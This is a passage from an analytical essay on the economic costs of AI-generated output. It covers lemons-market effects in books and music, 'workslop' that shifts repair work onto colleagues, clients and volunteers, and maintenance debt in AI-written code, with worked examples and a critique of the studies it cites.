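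Advertisers can also buy cheap AI output to use as advertisements. How audiences react seems to depend partly on whether they know AI was used. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites experiments in which people thought less of a brand after learning that it had used generative AI, particularly if the AI had replaced human creators entirely. It also cites a 2019 experiment in which customers responded to sales chatbots much as they did to human agents until they learned they were dealing with a bot, after which purchases fell sharply. A company that saves money by using AI to make an advertisement may therefore be relying on customers not finding out.

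### The lemons argument

The economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know more than buyers in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which takes its title from slang for a bad used car. Applied to AI content, his argument has three premises:

1. Buyers can't tell good work from bad before they pay.
2. They therefore pay a price that reflects average quality.
3. Producers whose good work costs more than that price leave the market.

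Each time a producer of good work leaves, average quality falls, which lowers the price and drives out more producers. Eventually buyers may find only bad work on sale, even if they would have paid enough for good work.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, adds a condition for when buyers stop trying to tell the difference. Let g measure how well an inspection separates the two kinds of work, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Let Δq be the difference in value between good and bad work, and c the cost of inspecting one item. Inspection is worthwhile only if

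g × Δq ≥ c

Suppose a carefully researched guidebook is worth $20 to a buyer and an AI imitation is worth $5, so that Δq is $15. If reading the preview takes time worth $3 and has a g of 0.4, its benefit is $6 and the buyer should read it. If better models make the previews look more alike and g falls to 0.1, the benefit is only $1.50 and the buyer should skip it. A buyer who skips it will pay up to the average value of the books on offer:

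average value = λ × $20 + (1 − λ) × $5

where λ is the share of carefully researched guides. Suppose there are 100 of these and 100 imitations. The researched guides come in four groups of 25, whose authors need to earn $14, $12, $10.50 or $9 per copy. The market then unravels completely:

| Researched guides left | Imitations | Average value | Authors who leave next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $12.50 | those who need $14 |
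| 75 | 100 | $11.43 | those who need $12 |
| 50 | 100 | $10.00 | those who need $10.50 |
| 25 | 100 | $8.00 | those who need $9 |
| 0 | 100 | $5.00 | none |

Each lost guide was worth more to buyers than it cost to produce. With only 60 imitations, the average value would start at about $14.40 and no author would leave. Cheap production can therefore drive authors out of a market by increasing the number of imitations, even if the imitations get no better.

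In this model, as AI work improves, inspection becomes harder to justify, but buyers also lose less by skipping it. Cao accepts that when AI work is as good as human work and people simply consume it, replacing the more expensive producer may be efficient. He is concerned about fields such as research, where people become experts by doing the work.

### Whether the premises hold

Listeners have trouble recognising AI music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported on a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries. Among those who used streaming services, 74% didn't think they had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data showed that 57% of people did. If both figures described the same group, at least 31% of listeners would be mistaken.

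But the lemons argument holds only if buyers can't recognise bad work, and a reader can reject a dull book from its preview without knowing whether AI wrote it. Amazon's customers apparently can recognise bad work to some extent, since AI books sell less and get lower star ratings.

The second premise fits some markets much better than others. AI ebooks cost $7.93 on average and the rest of the sample $16.53, so sellers don't all receive one price, though the two groups also cover different subjects. Subscriptions are closer to Akerlof's market. Kindle Unlimited members pay a fixed fee to borrow as many of its books as they like, so they pay nothing extra for a better book. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the lead in revenue share of novels without AI text over novels with substantial AI text was 8.4 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available on Kindle Unlimited.

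The third premise has the least support so far. Established authors have published more, and the artists who left the image marketplace were apparently the weaker ones, whereas Akerlof's argument predicts that the best will leave. The falling revenue per novel is a warning, because authors may take years to give up, but it is not yet evidence that they are leaving in large numbers.

Job applications resemble Akerlof's market more closely, because employers can't inspect the work before hiring. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models, tailoring a letter to a particular job took effort, and employers were willing to pay more for applicants who had done it. They no longer were once AI could write such letters. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about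 ability from the letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

This is good evidence for the first two premises in a market that relied on writing as a sign of something else. The letter was useful because it took effort to write, and AI removed that effort. A novel is useful because people enjoy reading it, so making writing easier doesn't destroy its value in the same way. The study also looks at who gets hired, and doesn't show that able workers then leave.

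### Reputation, ranking, labels and refunds

Akerlof's premises describe a single sale between strangers, but most markets have ways of making sales less anonymous. Readers return to authors they like and avoid those who have disappointed them. Publishers also have reputations to protect. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. They also describe an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies. Reputation is a weak check on sellers who can drop a pen name once it attracts bad reviews. It also does little to help talented first-time novelists, because readers can't easily tell them from other newcomers.

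Platforms can use rankings to hide poor work, as Deezer does with AI tracks. But a ranking based on sales or viewing time can promote poor work if bots or curiosity raise those numbers. A platform may also have little reason to favour costlier work. The image marketplace sold more pictures after it admitted AI images, and it keeps about two-thirds of the net price.

Labels tell buyers which works are AI-generated, and 80% of the people in Deezer's survey wanted them on AI music. The marketplace Goldberg and Lam studied required labels and showed them to everyone, and AI and other images continued to sell side by side. But the labels may not be the reason, because the platform also reviewed every submission by hand and Goldberg and Lam had no unlabelled marketplace to compare it with. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers.

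Creators have a financial reason not to label AI work, because some viewers avoid it. Suppose a video would earn $100 without a label and $80 with one. If the platform catches 70% of concealed AI videos and each one caught earns only $50, concealment brings in $65 on average, so the maker earns more by labeling the video. If the platform catches only 30%, concealment brings in $85 on average, so the maker will hide the AI.

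In a mathematical model of this choice, Wu and colleagues find that compulsory labels are best for a platform only when AI is moderately good and moderately cheaper than human work. If AI work is poor, labels mainly discourage people from using it, without improving what viewers see. If it is very good, labels drive viewers away from work they would have enjoyed. Creators as a group earn less under compulsory labels in either case, so platforms and creators are likely to disagree about labelling.

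Detection has become more practical than the model assumes, at least for text. Wu and colleagues cite older research in which detectors often got fewer than 80% of cases right. The version of Pangram's detector that Chakrabarty and colleagues used wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts in tests and missed 0.14% of AI texts. But small error rates add up over a whole book. If a novel contains 300 separately tested passages and the errors are independent, about one human-written novel in nine would have at least one false flag. A shop that labelled books because of a single flagged passage would therefore wrongly accuse many authors. A threshold such as 25% avoids this.

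A label alone also doesn't change who gets paid. Cao points out that YouTube doesn't limit a video's reach or earnings just because its maker has disclosed using AI. On a platform that pays by views, labelled videos remain profitable unless viewers skip them.

Refunds make the seller bear some of the cost of a disappointing product. Suppose two $5 guides each sell 100 copies, and customers return 10% of the researched guides and 60% of the AI ones. The sellers keep $450 and $200. That rewards the better guide, but the AI guide still earns ten times the $20 it cost to make, so refunds alone won't stop anyone from producing more like it. Refunds also depend on the customer noticing the fault. A walker will return a guide that leads to a locked gate, but someone who follows bad advice from an AI health book may never connect the advice with its effects.

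## Costs passed on to colleagues, clients and outsiders

An employee who receives a bad report from a colleague usually has to repair it to meet the deadline, and doesn't bill anyone for the work. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, has complained about unreviewed AI output landing on coworkers. Southern adds that freelance marketplaces show rising demand for people paid to clean up after AI.

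### When a rough draft becomes workslop

Suppose an analyst gets a ten-page market brief from a model in five minutes. The analyst could forward it to a colleague with a note saying it is an AI draft with unchecked figures and asking whether the structure works. The colleague then spends ten minutes on the structure and ignores the numbers. If the analyst sends it as finished work instead, the colleague discovers halfway through that two of the market sizes contradict each other, and spends the afternoon on research the analyst should have done.

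Only the second version is workslop. The file is identical in both cases, so the label depends on whether the sender presents it as finished and who then does the missing work. De Fine Licht (2026) similarly argues in *AI Workslop* that a team may agree to treat AI drafts as provisional, because the people who will do the extra work have accepted it. Clients and patients usually haven't accepted such an arrangement.

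De Fine Licht, a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology, points out that workslop, such as a hollow report, may come from someone who made no effort or from someone who worked hard on an unfamiliar subject and couldn't tell that the model's answer was shallow. The recipient has to make the same repairs either way, but a reprimand is unlikely to help the second sender.

### Checking the $9 million estimate

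The word "workslop" comes from researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 US desk workers, describing workslop without using the name. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% had received some in the past month and spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. The researchers used respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month, or more than $9 million a year for a large organisation.

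These two amounts don't match if every employee loses $186. A firm with 10,000 staff would then lose $22.3 million a year. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* explains the difference. The $186 is the cost "per affected employee", and BetterUp counts only the 40% who receive workslop:

$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 0.40 = $8.9 million

ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* gives the share as 41%, which brings the total to just over $9 million, or about $75 a month per employee when averaged across all staff. But BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* describes the $186 simply as the monthly cost per employee. Multiplying that figure by the total number of employees would give about 2.5 times the survey's estimate.

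The inputs are all people's recollections, and they don't fit together very well. *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the research team's later paper, reports that recipients lost about 3.4 hours a month. At 1 hour and 56 minutes per instance, that is fewer than two instances a month. BetterUp also estimates that 15.4% of the work people receive is workslop. Both figures can be right only if a typical recipient gets about 11 pieces of work a month, which seems low if emails count.

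Estimates of how many people send workslop depend heavily on the question asked. Axios reports that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. BetterUp reports that 53% of employees send workslop at least some of the time, close to the 52.7% in the later paper. The 53% could include someone who sent one careless email in a year, so it doesn't mean that half of all employees regularly burden their colleagues.

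BetterUp also has a commercial interest in these findings. In its summary of the research, it says the remedies are trust and a confident attitude to AI, neither of which "comes from a better AI tool", and it ends with an advertisement for its coaching platform. It also says that team trust "reduces workslop by 61%". But respondents answered the survey only once, so the results can show that trusting teams report less workslop, not that trust reduces it. People may well trust their colleagues less because those colleagues send them workslop.

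### How much of the cost comes from AI

People wrote padded memos and confusing slides long before AI. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist who worked on the survey, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that an instance of workslop takes about 20 minutes longer to deal with than if the sender hadn't used AI. If so, the recipient would have lost the other 96 of the 116 minutes anyway, and AI accounts for 20/116 of the $186, or about $32.

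That assumes the sender would have sent something equally unnecessary without AI. AI also makes it possible to send reports that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and for these the whole 116 minutes is due to AI. If a is the share of instances that wouldn't exist without AI, the average number of minutes that AI adds to each instance is

a × 116 + (1 − a) × 20

| Share of instances that exist only because of AI | Minutes due to AI per instance | Monthly cost per affected employee | Yearly cost for 10,000 staff |
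|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | $32 | $1.5 million |
| 25% | 44 | $71 | $3.4 million |
| 50% | 68 | $109 | $5.2 million |
| 100% | 116 | $186 | $8.9 million |

BetterUp calls its $9 million figure "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. But as an estimate of the time lost because of AI, it is the highest figure in this table. Nobody has measured *a*, and even the 20 minutes depends on recipients' guesses about how long they would have spent on a hypothetical document.

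The estimate also leaves out the time that senders saved. Suppose the same instances would have occurred without AI, but using it saved each sender 40 minutes and took an extra 20 from each recipient. The firm gained time overall, but it may still have lost money. If the sender earns $30 an hour and the recipient $90, the sender's 40 minutes are worth $20 and the recipient's 20 minutes cost $30.

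### What later surveys add

Higher-paid staff do seem to make many of the repairs. Founder Reports (2026), a business website, surveyed 2,078 employed US adults in April. It found that 57% of managers and more senior staff had fixed or redone a coworker's work that they thought relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of other staff. Overall, 45% had done so, but only 7% did it regularly; 22% had done it a few times and 16% once or twice.

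Managers may repair more partly because reviewing other people's work is their job. In the BetterUp survey, 40% of workslop came from peers, 18% went from employees to their managers, and 16% came from managers or people higher up, according to Fortune (2025). A vague AI-written instruction from a director can waste more time than a vague report from a junior, because a whole department may act on it.

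Founder Reports found the highest rate of repairs, 73%, at companies that require employees to use AI, compared with 30% at companies with no AI policy. Companies that require AI presumably produce more work with it, so their staff are more likely to come across a bad piece. The difference therefore doesn't show that a requirement makes each piece of work worse.

Walla's *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), an article in Hebrew from November, describes an international study in which about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. That is well above the 45% in the Founder Reports survey, but it counts checking as well as repairs. Two other surveys also report 66%, but for different things. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, it is the share of employees who had used AI output in their own work without evaluating it. In Zety's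 *Rise of Workslop Report*, it is the share who spend "up to 6 hours or more" a week correcting workslop, which could mean almost any amount of time.

The automation company Zapier surveyed more than 1,100 people who use AI at large US companies. According to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, they spent an average of four and a half hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, yet 92% said that AI made them more productive. These can both be true, because someone who saves eight hours of drafting and spends four and a half on corrections is still three and a half hours ahead. Much of this correction is an ordinary part of working with AI, and creates problems for others only when the user skips it. A quarter of the respondents reported customer complaints caused by low-quality AI output, and 28% said that stakeholders had rejected work.

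### Distrust of bad work and distrust of AI

About half of the people in the BetterUp survey thought less of a sender's creativity, ability and reliability after receiving workslop, and 32% didn't want to work with that person again. The recipients had already judged the work to be bad, and they might have reacted in much the same way to equally bad work made without AI. The résumé company Zety reports that 85% of employees trust a manager less after receiving workslop from them, but it surveyed only people who had encountered workslop.

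Founder Reports instead asked about work that people know involved AI, whatever its quality. Of the respondents, 43% trusted such work less and 20% trusted it more. Distrust was more common among people under 40 than among those aged 50 and over. These answers reflect attitudes to AI and don't measure how often AI-assisted work is wrong. But 77% of respondents said they review such work more carefully, so a sound report can take longer to read simply because the sender admitted to using AI.

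### Why the sender's sums come out differently

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and isn't in the price. When one employee sends another an unedited report, the firm as a whole bears the cost, but for the sender the reader's time is free. If editing a report would take the sender s minutes, and skipping it costs each of n readers x extra minutes, the firm's net gain from skipping it is

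s − n × x

Suppose editing takes 30 minutes and saves each reader 10. If the sender skips the editing, the firm gains 20 minutes with one reader, breaks even with three, and loses 90 minutes with twelve. The sender saves 30 minutes in every case and may not know how many people will open the file.

De Fine Licht wouldn't accept the one-reader case as easily as an accountant might, because harming someone generally counts for more than giving someone else an equal benefit. On that view, a net gain alone doesn't justify a sender taking a colleague's time. A firm has a practical reason to agree, because if the same careful colleague always fixes the work, the total can look healthy until that person leaves.

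Senders may also barely notice that they are making work for others. De Fine Licht cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people reported die rolls through a machine. People were much more willing to have the machine cheat for them when they could give it a vague goal instead of telling it outright to lie. Similarly, someone who types "draft the report" can create an afternoon's work for a colleague without having chosen to. De Fine Licht acknowledges that the comparison is only partial, since most people who send workslop aren't trying to deceive anyone.

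### When the cost leaves the firm

Once work goes to a client, outsiders may find its defects without being paid to look for them. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the federal employment department on the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients. The fee was A$440,000 according to the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, or about US$289,000 according to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop,’ Hurting Productivity and Team Trust* (2025). Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

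The refund went to the department, which had accepted and published the report. Rudge, who did the checking that Deloitte and the department had both skipped, was not a party to the contract. The department maintained that the corrections didn't change the report's recommendations. If the recommendations had been wrong, people on benefits would have been harmed most.

In court, an invented citation makes work for the other side. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers had to search for the decisions and then tell the judge they couldn't find them. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, noting that fake opinions waste opponents' and courts' time and may deprive the client of genuine arguments. The practice continued despite the publicity, and by the end of 2025 a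 database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of rulings from around the world on invented material.

Fines don't necessarily compensate the people who lost time. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. The money went to the court, which awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, partly because they hadn't spotted the fabrications.

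Volunteers have even less protection. The open-source program curl, which transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws. ITPro lists such bug bounties among the things slop is clogging up. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by curl's leader Daniel Stenberg, says that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour each, and that only about 5% of reports so far that year had been genuine. At the low end of 1.5 person-hours per report, that is 28.5 hours spent on 19 false reports for every real flaw. AI wasn't the sole cause, since Stenberg classed only about a fifth of the reports as AI slop. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

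Moderators at arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before journals review them, have a similar problem. Its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". An author who uses AI to produce an extra paper saves weeks of work, but a moderator still has to check it. In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

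### Which remedies move the cost back

A remedy for an externality should make senders take account of the time other people lose. Disclosing AI use doesn't do this on its own. It gives readers a reason to be careful, and the Founder Reports survey suggests they then spend more time on the work. It also exposes honest senders to distrust that others avoid by keeping quiet about AI. The University of Melbourne article reports that covert use was common among 32,352 workers in 47 countries.

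A note about what the sender has checked would be more useful. If the sender writes that the revenue figures match the accounts but that nobody has checked the market forecast, the reader can go straight to checking the forecast. Writing the note also takes some effort, because the sender has to either check the revenue figures or lie about having checked them.

Readers can also refuse the work. Boran (2026), in *The fight against AI workslop*, describes a start-up executive, Rick Manelius, who won't read AI text that the sender hasn't bothered to edit. People have started calling this "AI;DR", for "AI; didn't read". It takes the reader a minute and leaves the repair with the sender, as a remedy should. But it works badly when the sender is the reader's boss, and readers aren't good at telling who used AI. Boran cites a 2023 study in which detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native English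 speakers as machine-written. Detectors have improved since then, but even a perfect one would identify only how somebody wrote a report, not whether it had any substance. Some people with dyslexia, for example, use AI to write down what they already know. Returning a report because it lacks a source for its main figure is fairer, and works equally well on bad human writing.

Penalties can make careless work unprofitable if the sender knows the risk. Looking up ten citations might take a lawyer half an hour, which costs $150 at $300 an hour. With a $5,000 fine, the check is worthwhile if the lawyer has more than a 3% chance of filing an invented case and getting caught. Yet lawyers keep filing invented cases, so many probably don't know that models make them up or don't think about it.

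Inside firms, penalties may backfire. Liebscher and colleagues found that people who felt unable to speak up safely at work sent more workslop, as did people whose employers encouraged them to use AI. De Fine Licht argues that punishment would make employees even less willing to admit that they had no time to check something. He would have the firm deal with its own part in the problem first, and then reserve formal sanctions for serious, avoidable harm and for people who repeatedly unload work on others for their own advantage.

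A fee works on people who send large numbers of weak submissions to strangers. Suppose a bug report takes $1 of effort to generate and earns $500 if it is genuine. Without a fee, it is worth sending if it has more than a 0.2% chance of being genuine. Now suppose the sender has to pay a deposit, d, and loses it if the report is false. With p for the chance that the report is genuine, it is worth sending only if

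p × $500 − (1 − p) × d > $1

A $20 deposit raises the required chance to about 4%. A careful researcher whose reports are genuine 80% of the time loses only $4 per report on average. Abolishing the bounty, as curl did, removes the reward for false reports but also costs that researcher $400 per report. However, some good researchers can't easily pay a deposit, and the project has to judge disputed reports fairly while holding the money.

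A quota limits the people who submit the most papers, whether or not their work is careless. It barely reduces the total if most people are already below the limit, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit. According to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) in Times Higher Education, arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, more than in September, despite its new limit. That was only the limit's first month, and submissions might have risen further without it. A thin paper also uses as much of the quota as a careful one, so authors have a reason to submit their best work only if they have more papers than the quota allows.

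Banning AI would prevent reports that people write only because AI makes it quick. For other reports, if Liebscher's figure is right, even a perfectly enforced ban would save the recipient only 20 of the 116 minutes, and the sender would lose whatever time AI had saved. But some employees would keep using AI secretly, and colleagues would no longer know which documents needed extra checking.

Where employers have caused the problem themselves, a simpler option is to set clearer standards and allow time for checking. In Zety's survey of people who had encountered workslop, 57% wanted clearer quality standards, 44% wanted more time for review and editing, and 39% wanted stronger accountability for mistakes. Suppose a manager asks an analyst for 40 reports a month, and each takes four hours to write with AI and another four to check properly. In a 160-hour month, the analyst can write and check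 20. If the manager insists on 40, the analyst will have no time to check any of them, and the readers will have to do it.

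## Maintenance debt in AI-written code and documents

Unchecked work usually takes up a colleague's or client's time soon after it arrives, but other AI output works well at first and creates extra work much later. Suppose an agent writes an app to track a warehouse's returned goods, and it works. A year later the warehouse starts offering exchanges, and a programmer discovers that the refund rule appears in six places in the code, slightly different in each, so a change that should have taken one day takes five. The four extra days come from maintenance debt, the future work that a buyer takes on by accepting output that is hard to understand, change or keep correct.

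### Principal, interest and bugs

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in 1992, in a report on WyCash, an investment portfolio program. He argued that releasing code that isn't quite right is like borrowing money: it gets the product out sooner and does little harm if the programmers soon repay the debt by rewriting the code. Until then, the time they lose to its faults is the interest. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, describe the principal as the work needed to modernise and restructure the code, and the interest as the extra work it adds to every later change.

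In the returns app, the principal is the work of merging the six copies of the refund rule into one. Say that takes six days. The interest is four days each time the rule changes. If P is the principal, i is the interest per change and n is the number of changes still to come, repaying the debt saves time when

n × i > P

Here two more changes are enough to justify the merger, because they would cost eight extra days.

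A bug makes a program do the wrong thing, while maintenance debt can make even a correct program hard to change. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. The coding agent Devin introduced a bug into the web-scraping tool Firecrawl by adding a line that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Claude Code added debt to the archiving program ArchiveBox with code that silently ignored any error while loading a data file. The program still ran, but anyone investigating missing data would have had no error message to start from.

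Maintenance debt differs from a loan in several ways. A lender checks whether the borrower can repay and sends regular statements. Nobody does this for a programmer, so a firm that accepts AI code without reading it may not know that it has taken on debt. A loan also has an agreed interest rate, while the interest on bad code comes due only when someone has to work on it. A tangled module that nobody touches costs nothing for years, then becomes very expensive when it has to be updated, for example because the tax rules have changed.

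Code that a firm throws away leaves no maintenance debt, so rough AI code suits prototypes. This only works if the firm discards the prototype, which it may not do after a successful demonstration. Anderson and colleagues also consider rough AI code relatively safe for new products whose early code will need major revision anyway. They consider it riskiest when inexperienced programmers add it to old systems. They base their advice on interviews, press reports and an economic model, so a firm can't use it to estimate how much more debt the riskier uses would create.

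### How upkeep accumulates

James Shore (2026), in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, offers a simple model of how upkeep consumes a team's time. Each month spent writing code creates 10 days of upkeep over the following year and 5 days in every year after that. Upkeep means bug fixes, cleaning up and updates, not new features. The team can write new code only in the time that remains:

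new code per month = k × (1 − share of time spent on upkeep)

where k is 1 for a team that writes by hand and 2 for one whose output AI has doubled.

With 260 working days in a year, maintaining a month's worth of code takes 3.8% of the team's time in the code's first year and 1.9% after that. This maintenance adds up as the team writes more code, so the share of its time left for new code falls from 100% in the first month to 62% after a year, just under half after two and a half years and 12% after ten years.

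Now suppose the team adopts AI after three years. The table shows how much new code it writes per month, counted in months of uninterrupted work by hand. The rows differ in how much upkeep the AI code needs compared with the same amount of handwritten code:

| Upkeep of AI code | First month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Total over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 15.3 |
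| Twice as much | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 12.2 |
| The same | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 20.7 |
| Half as much | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 30.6 |

If AI code needs twice as much upkeep as handwritten code, the gain in output disappears in about half a year, and after two years the team has written no more in total than it would have by hand. If it needs the same upkeep, monthly output drops below its level before AI after 19 months, and below that of a team without AI after about four years. Output stays at double that of a team without AI only if AI code needs half the upkeep, because total upkeep then grows exactly as it would have without AI.

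Shore concludes that unless AI reduces upkeep in proportion to the speed it adds, the team trades a temporary gain for "permanent indenture". That seems too strong for a team whose AI code needs the same upkeep as code written by hand. In four years, that team has written 35% more than it would have by hand, and it has slowed down because it has more software to maintain. Whether it is worse off depends on whether the extra software earns more than its upkeep costs.

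Using AI to build things that nobody had thought worth paying for may not be worthwhile. Jack Vanlightly's essay *Raise the ambition threshold* argues that someone has to operate, secure, monitor, upgrade and eventually retire every new system, however cheap it was to build, and a firm has only so much capacity for this. Vanlightly would therefore use AI on more ambitious projects and leave many of the earlier ideas unbuilt.

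A team that stops using AI still has to maintain the code it wrote with it. If the team in the "same" row stopped after two years, it would write 0.19 months of new code per month, compared with 0.31 if it had never started. It could recover some of that time by deleting features that few people use, but the model doesn't include this.

Shore's inputs come from an imagined poll of 50 developers, not from measurements, and he says the exact figures don't matter for his argument. The resulting curve fits his experience as a consultant to start-ups, which tended to call him in after five to nine years because their teams had slowed down. A buyer most needs to know which row of the table real AI code belongs in.

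### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of debt in open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers found 806 such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and dated each adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. The adoptions ran from January 2024 to March 2025. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such files, used the same programming languages and had similar recent histories.

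The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in the two groups. If the adopters' output grows by 40% while the comparison group's grows by 10%, the estimated effect of Cursor is roughly 30 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have had similar trends without Cursor. Their trends were similar in the months before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

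In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have without Cursor, but this gain disappeared after two months. They added 29% more lines on average over the whole period, which ended in August 2025, while the number of commits (saved sets of changes) didn't rise significantly. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by nearly 42%. Both stayed high after the extra speed disappeared.

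These increases partly reflect the greater amount of code, since both measures are totals for a whole project. After accounting for the growth in code, He and colleagues found that Cursor raised complexity by 9%. If complexity is a fair guide to upkeep, the upkeep Cursor's code needed was closer to that of other code than to double it.

The study also estimates how much complexity slows later work. Its coefficient of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale means that doubling complexity multiplies the number of lines added by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a cut of 39%. The paper gives the cut as 64.5%, but this seems to be a slip, because 64.5% is the gain from halving complexity (2^0.718 = 1.645). On the corrected figure, the measured 42% rise in complexity would reduce output by about 22%.

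Debt therefore can't explain why a gain of three to five times vanished in two months. He et al. suggest that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Their data can't confirm this, because a settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not that anyone kept using it.

The evidence on quality is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. Lines added rose under all three statistical methods used, but one method showed no significant rise in warnings or complexity. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and may have had less code review than a company would require. Cursor's agent mode became the default only in February 2025, so the results apply to tools well behind current ones.

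### What is left of the faults in AI commits

Liu and colleagues examined individual changes instead of whole projects. They collected about 302,600 commits that listed one of five AI assistants as an author, drawn from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran code checkers on the files before and after each commit and counted a problem as introduced if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

This produced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, untidy patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Errors made up 6.0% and possible security problems 4.7%. All the issues came from 9% of the commits, which averaged 17.5 each, so a firm might find most of them by closely checking a small share of its changes.

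The study doesn't show that AI code has more issues than human code, because it has no human baseline. Programmers often use AI without recording it, so the researchers couldn't be sure that any set of unlabelled commits was purely human. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748), but they introduced more errors and security problems than they fixed.

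Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. A surviving issue isn't necessarily harmful, since an unused variable can sit in a file for years without delaying anyone. And an issue may have disappeared because someone deleted the whole file rather than fixing the issue. The classification is also imperfect. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, 86% of the issues were real and 85% of the survival labels were correct.

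Of the issues introduced less than three months earlier, 21.3% survived, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If teams were steadily working through the backlog, a smaller share of the old issues should remain. Programmers seem to make most repairs within weeks and then leave the remaining issues alone. But the older commits came from a different mix of projects and tools, which could hide a slow decline.

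### How hard other people find AI code to change

The most direct way to measure maintenance debt is to hand the code to someone else and time them. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a small web application, about half with AI assistance. In the second, the other 75 each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase without AI.

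The median time was 136 minutes for people who extended AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for people who extended code written without AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The experiment found no sign of maintenance debt, but a slowdown of about a fifth is still possible. Scores for code quality and test coverage were almost identical in the two groups.

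The one hint of trouble was that people who extended AI-assisted code made a complicated section worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for people who extended code written without AI. They were also more likely to simplify one. This might matter after fifty changes, though it hardly does after one afternoon's change.

Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when developers mostly used AI to complete lines or answer questions. Those developers had usually read the code they submitted, but someone who delegates the whole task to an agent may not have. The result is good evidence that AI assistance doesn't have to create debt when a professional supervises it closely.

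Newer studies follow agents' code in real projects, and their results conflict. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, and that humans did about 83% of the work on the AI files. The files could have changed less because the code was sound, because few people used it, or because nobody understood it well enough to change it. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines lasted about as long as human ones but needed more bug fixes.

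*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how much such findings depend on the method. The researchers tracked 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects and analysed them in 88 different ways. Code from agents that a person supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code whichever reasonable method they used. Developers changed code from Devin, which works on its own, sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But those comparisons treated every line as independent, and lines in one project often change together. Once the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons still showed Devin's code being changed sooner. The finding that agents' code needs more bug fixes also depended on how the researchers decided which changes were fixes.

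### When agents inherit agents' code

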